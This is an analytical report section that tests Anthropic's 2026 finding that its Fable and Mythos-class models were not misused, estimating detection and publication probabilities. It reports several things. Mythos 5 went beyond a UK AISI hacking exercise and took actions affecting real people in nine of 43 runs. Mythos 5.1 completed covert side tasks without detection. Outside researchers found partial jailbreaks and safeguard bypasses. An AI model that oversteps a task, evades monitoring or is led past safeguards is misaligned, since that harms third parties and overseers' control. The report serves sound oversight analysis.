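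Flat statistics are still useful against extreme claims. If AI had made phishing ten times as common by early 2025, the figures that Lukošiūtė and Swanda examined would probably have looked very different. But the same figures can't rule out a small effect, even one that harms many people. The FBI received about 1,009,000 complaints of all kinds in 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. If AI had been responsible for 20,000 of the 2025 complaints, removing them would reduce the annual increase from 17 percent to 15 percent, and nobody looking at the totals would notice. Other changes can also hide the effect of AI. If AI had increased phishing by 10 percent in the spring of 2023, the drop after Freenom's closure would have hidden the increase.

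## A worked test of one finding of no misuse

Anthropic gave two versions of its statement about misuse of its most capable models in its September 2026 report. In the introduction, it wrote that none of the misuse cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models, "with the exception of one illicit distillation case". In the chapter on hacking, it wrote that "no malicious activity was found" on Fable or Mythos-class models. The first covers all seven harm areas, but only the cases that Anthropic chose to publish. The second covers only hacking but, taken literally, includes cases that Anthropic found and did not publish.

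The exception is apparently Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities. This is the only distillation case in which Anthropic names Fable as a target.

### Which models, which users and which months

"Mythos-class" is Anthropic's name for the tier above its Opus models. The first was Mythos Preview, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of April 7. Only selected organisations could use it, through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. On June 9, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of a newer model. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to the Glasswing partners. By then there were roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

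Three days later Anthropic withdrew both models. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Fable returned on July 1, after the government lifted its controls, a change the US Commerce Secretary also confirmed (Fortune, 2026). By the end of August, Fable had been available to the public for about 65 days of the nine-month reporting window.

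The window also includes operations based on when Anthropic disrupted them, not when they began. Suppose new operations misusing Fable began at a steady rate from July 1, and the time Anthropic took to stop each one was exponentially distributed with a mean of three months. By August 31, Anthropic would have stopped only about 28 percent of them.

It is also unclear what counts as use of Fable. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic does not explain which model it would list if someone asked Fable for malicious software and Opus 4.8 answered. If it lists Opus, misuse that the classifiers redirect would not appear in Fable's record.

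If misuse includes deliberately breaking the developer's rules, the contractors who used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work in the spring misused a Mythos-class model during the window. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, describes what appears to be the same incident and says the group asked the model only for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. Since Anthropic counts no Mythos case in its September report, it must have used "misuse cases" in a narrower sense.

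### How well each explanation predicts the finding

Five explanations could account for the lack of cases, and several may be true at once. The safeguards may have worked, access may have been too restricted, the period may have been too short, people may have used other models, or Anthropic may have missed the misuse. The table gives a rough judgement of how likely the finding would be under each explanation. The last two rows assume Anthropic had a 30 percent chance of detecting each operation and published half of those it detected, so each operation had a 15 percent chance of appearing in the report.

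| If this were true | Chance of the finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stopped nearly all harmful use of Fable | 80 percent | Anthropic might still have published a blocked attempt |
| Vetting kept offenders away from Mythos | 90 percent, for Mythos only | Anyone could use Fable |
| Fable drew misuse as often as Opus 5, but for too short a time | 19 percent | The estimate rests on one case and could be far off |
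| People who would have misused Fable chose other models | 90 percent | Anthropic would list the case under another model or never see it |
| Three operations misused Fable | 61 percent | 0.85³ |
| Twenty operations misused Fable | 4 percent | 0.85²⁰ |

The finding is only weak evidence that the safeguards worked, rather than that a few operations were missed. A reader who first thought it equally likely that the safeguards had worked and that three operations had misused Fable would now put the probability at 57 percent for the first and 43 percent for the second. The finding is much better evidence against widespread misuse. By the rule of three, the upper limit is 20 operations. For hacking the limit is ten, because Anthropic said it had found none, so its choice of what to publish no longer matters.

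Anthropic may publish more than half of such cases, the share assumed here. It chooses notable and novel cases, and the first serious misuse of its best public model would be both. But it might have been reluctant to publish such a case, which would have been embarrassing so soon after it persuaded the government to let it sell the model again.

Most of the support for the first explanation comes from tests. Outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief trial. Another outside tester found that Fable complied with none of its single harmful requests about hacking, even when the tester added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

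Researchers at Amazon did find a way past some of the safeguards, which led to the government's order. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, so the bypass seems to have added little to what people could already do with other models. Anthropic has since trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Still, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible yet and that someone will likely find a universal jailbreak eventually.

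A serious failure of the safeguards might not show up as a misuse case. The classifiers that block requests also supply many of the signals that start investigations, so a user who gets past them is more likely to get help and less likely to be noticed. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for these models reduces but does not eliminate this problem.

Opus 5 provides a rough check on whether Fable's 65 days were too short. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 came out on July 24, and a reseller's customer used the model for the poxvirus grant application within the remaining 39 days of the window. If that was the only Opus 5 case, and publishable misuse of Fable occurred at the same daily rate, the expected number of Fable cases in 65 days would be 1.7, and the chance of none would be 19 percent.

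One case is a poor basis for a rate, though. The 95 percent interval for the expected number of cases runs from 0.04 to 9.3, so the chance of seeing no cases could be anywhere from 96 percent to about 0.01 percent. Opus 5 may also have had more users than Fable, since many subscribers had to pay for Fable with usage credits after July 7. The Opus 5 case shows that misuse of a new model can come to light within weeks, but it can't show that 65 days were long enough for misuse of Fable to do so.

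### The bird flu researcher

Anthropic argues that safeguards push people towards weaker models. Its example is the bird flu researcher it discovered in May 2026, before Fable's launch. The research concerned how highly pathogenic bird flu viruses adapt to mammals and how they cause severe disease beyond the respiratory tract. These viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently from person to person.

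The researcher planned to introduce mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and with airborne spread, then study the results in animals. Labels on the data suggested that the research group probably had the virus samples. The work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain, or lead to a laboratory accident. The researcher worked at a credible institution but hid their identity and location from Anthropic.

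The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 until Anthropic retired that model, and then Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says the researcher used these models because the classifiers on its stronger ones block this kind of work. It judged that Claude mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design, and helped much less than a more capable model would have.

This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards limited the uplift. A researcher who needs a new model and picks Haiku 4.5 when stronger ones are available seems to expect the stronger ones to refuse. But Anthropic describes no refused attempts on those models, and the researcher may have preferred a cheaper one. A record of blocked requests from the same account would help settle this. Anthropic found the researcher before Fable's launch, so the case can't show that Fable's safeguards deterred anyone. It only makes that more plausible, because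 Fable launched with broader restrictions on biology than earlier models.

The Zhipu case is more direct evidence of displacement. Zhipu researchers had built hacking exercises from public data on software flaws, and wanted a leading American model to solve them so they could train their own model on the answers. They tried Fable first, but gave up on it because its safeguards degraded the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. They used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's answers.

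In both cases the misuse continued, so they support a claim about safeguards but not a claim that misuse is absent. If Anthropic had announced in May that nobody was using its strongest models for dangerous work on bird flu, that might well have been true, but a reader would have been wrong to conclude that nobody was using Claude for it.

Anthropic could see where the bird flu researcher went only because the researcher stayed with Claude. If ten people give up on Fable and use open-weight models on their own computers, Fable's record looks the same as if they had abandoned their plans. How much harm displacement prevents also depends on where people go. The bird flu researcher ended up with models that could not do expert-level biology, while Zhipu moved to another company's best model and may have lost little.

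### What later evidence changes

Several later documents narrow the finding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, one day after the reporting window closed, so the finding does not cover those models or their successors. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but that model lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards had restricted at launch. In tests, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. It was also unusually good at completing covert side tasks without detection, which Anthropic regards as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

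Restricted access is also now a weaker explanation for any future lack of Mythos cases, because every enterprise customer can use a security product that runs on Mythos 5.1, although direct use of the model still requires vetting. Conditions have also changed for Fable 5 since the summer, as Anthropic has relaxed the biology restrictions and the retention rule.

The number of exceptions is also uncertain. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions White House claims that Moonshot, another Chinese company, had distilled Fable. Anthropic wrote that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed to it over ten days went to Opus models, so some could have gone to Fable. If the White House is right, either there were at least two cases or Zhipu is not the exception Anthropic meant. The article does not give the evidence for the claims,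 so they are a reason to ask Anthropic about Moonshot but not enough to reject its count.

In another incident, the UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual hacking safeguards off. In nine runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had not asked for these actions, so the finding about human misuse still stands, but it would be wrong to cite it as evidence that Mythos 5 had harmed nobody.

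### The strongest wording the evidence allows

A careful reader could say this much:

Anthropic chose to publish some of the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of these, an attempt at distillation, involved Claude Fable, and none involved a Mythos-class model with restricted access. Anthropic also reported finding no malicious hacking with Fable or the restricted models. Fable had been in general use for about nine weeks. Contractors had used Mythos Preview without permission, but Anthropic did not include this among its cases. At least one organisation turned to other models because of Fable's safeguards.

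To support the stronger claim that misuse of Fable was rare, Anthropic would have to publish:

- the number of people who used Fable and the number of sessions, for each route of access
- the number of accounts whose requests went to Opus 4.8 instead, how many of those accounts reviewers judged to be misusing the model, and which model Anthropic lists in such cases
- its recall on planted misuse that has already got past the blocking classifiers
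- the number of Fable and Mythos cases that it investigated but did not publish, including those still open on August 31
- how many of the people in its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus cases had tried Fable first, and what happened when they did

A second search of the same traffic would also help, because a first search can miss cases. When Anthropic looked for tests in which Claude had broken into real systems, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

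Anthropic probably can't do the same for Fable's first summer. It deletes customer data from these models after 30 days in almost all cases, so most of the July and August conversations should be gone. The stronger claim would have to cover a later period, and Anthropic would have to run the tests while it still has the data. If those tests showed a 0.75 probability of detecting a hacking operation, and Anthropic then found none, the upper 95 percent limit on the expected number of operations would be four.
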